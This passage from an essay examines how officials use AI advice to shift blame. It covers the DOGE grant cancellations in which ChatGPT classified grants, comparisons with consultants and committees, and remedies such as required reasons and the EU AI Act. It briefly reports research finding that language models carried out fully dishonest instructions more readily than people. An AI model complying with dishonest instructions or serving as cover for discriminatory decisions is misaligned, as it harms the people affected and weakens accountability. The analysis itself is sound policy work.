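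The government brought up ChatGPT in its defence only after the lawsuit had revealed that DOGE had used it. It argued that if anyone had sorted the grants by viewpoint, the chatbot had. McMahon replied that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument", in a passage reproduced on the SDNY Blog. DOGE had selected the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The court therefore treated ChatGPT's classifications as the government's own, as Ascher (2026) reports in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*.

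McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. Using an AI didn't let the government escape accountability in this case, but it took a year of litigation to establish who had decided what. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the full record, none of which mentioned DOGE's methods or ChatGPT. It produced about 3,700 more after the judge ordered it to, and the facts came from these and from sworn testimony. Most people who lose a grant or a bus route have no such means of finding out who made the decision. The plaintiffs had sued the two DOGE officials only in their official capacities, so the government lost the case, but the officials weren't held personally liable.

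### Whether consultants and committees do the same job

This kind of cover is older than AI. Managers have long hired consultants to recommend redundancies they had already planned, and ministers have long set up inquiries to delay or share the blame. Rubel and colleagues agree that laundering doesn't require technology. Their first example is a university department chair who wants to abolish a subject. She gives the decision to a committee she knows will vote to abolish the subject, then tells angry colleagues that the committee decided.

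They also describe a chair who wants the same result and expects the same vote, but sets up the committee because she believes departments should govern themselves. This second chair launders nothing, because she has given up the decision and can honestly explain why. So an official who expected the advice, or agreed with it, didn't necessarily use it as cover. We need to know whether different advice could have changed the outcome. The humanities endowment's chairs had accepted their expert council's recommendations more than 90 per cent of the time, which was reasonable because several layers of specialists had reviewed each application.

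Still, an AI is more convenient than a consultant as cover. A consultant can refuse, and in the research by Köbis and colleagues, human agents were far less likely than language models to carry out completely dishonest instructions. A consultant also has something to lose, as Deloitte did when the Australian government asked it to return its final payment. Even a willing panel of scholars would have needed more than three weeks to write reasons for cancelling hundreds of grants.

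A court can also question consultants and committee members under oath. Nobody could question ChatGPT about what "DEI" meant in its answers, and the official who used the chatbot didn't know.

Using an AI as cover may leave better evidence than using a committee. An official who wants a committee to reach a particular conclusion can choose its members carefully and never write down why. Fox had to type his question, and the plaintiffs could then show the court exactly what he had asked. Ascher points out that such direct evidence of discrimination is extremely rare in constitutional cases. The risk to officials who use AI as cover therefore depends on whether anyone can obtain the records.

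### Making someone answer for the decision

The simplest remedy is to name the person responsible for each decision, but this works only if that person has the power to decide, knows where the advice came from and has time to check it. The humanities endowment had a named decision maker, and his name helped to hide who was in charge. If an organisation names a junior employee who must approve hundreds of AI recommendations a day, that employee becomes a crumple zone, blamed for errors they had little time to catch.

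A second remedy is to require written reasons for following the advice as well as for overriding it. Kentucky's judges had to give a reason only when they overrode the recommendation, and many organisations would find the same rule natural. But that rule makes following the advice the easier option, and only those who disagreed with the AI have to explain themselves on the record. Requiring reasons for both choices would remove this imbalance and help researchers tell whether an official had agreed with the advice or just gone along with it.

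However, reasons are no longer good evidence that an official thought about a decision, because an AI can write them. Every grant on the lists that ChatGPT helped to produce came with a reason. People can also give reasons that were not their motives, as the judges Esthappan interviewed did when they cited risk scores to justify harsh decisions. A reviewer could learn more by asking the named official to explain a few randomly chosen decisions in person, without the AI's text in front of them.

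The response to a mistake probably matters more than the paperwork. If an organisation investigates only when someone overrides an AI and turns out to be wrong, it creates the penalty *k* in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. It could avoid this by reviewing bad outcomes the same way whether or not the official followed the advice, and by including a random sample of decisions that nobody complained about. Some of the penalty would remain, because the organisation cannot control newspapers or juries.

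Equal treatment also has a drawback where the advice was protecting officials from unfair blame. If Kentucky had told judges that the recommendation would be no defence, some would probably have gone back to setting money bail. The state could instead have openly taken responsibility for the policy by saying that it expected some released defendants to offend and considered that risk acceptable. Judges would have kept their protection, and voters would have known whom to question.

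The European Union's AI Act puts some of these ideas into law for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, public benefits, policing and the courts. Companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to the tendency to trust machines too much, and disregard or reverse their output. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In most of these areas, people seriously affected by a decision made using such a system can demand an explanation of the AI's role in it. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months in areas such as hiring and benefits.

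These duties would help most against crumple zones, because they require the overseer to have real authority. They do less about fear of blame, because the Act lets an official reject an AI's output but doesn't require anyone to justify accepting it, and doesn't protect an official who rejects it for good reasons and turns out to be wrong. The Act also probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that a transport committee asked for budget ideas. The committee would have to make its own rule, such as recording in its minutes why members thought each of the four closures was justified, with reasons that don't depend on the AI having proposed 12.
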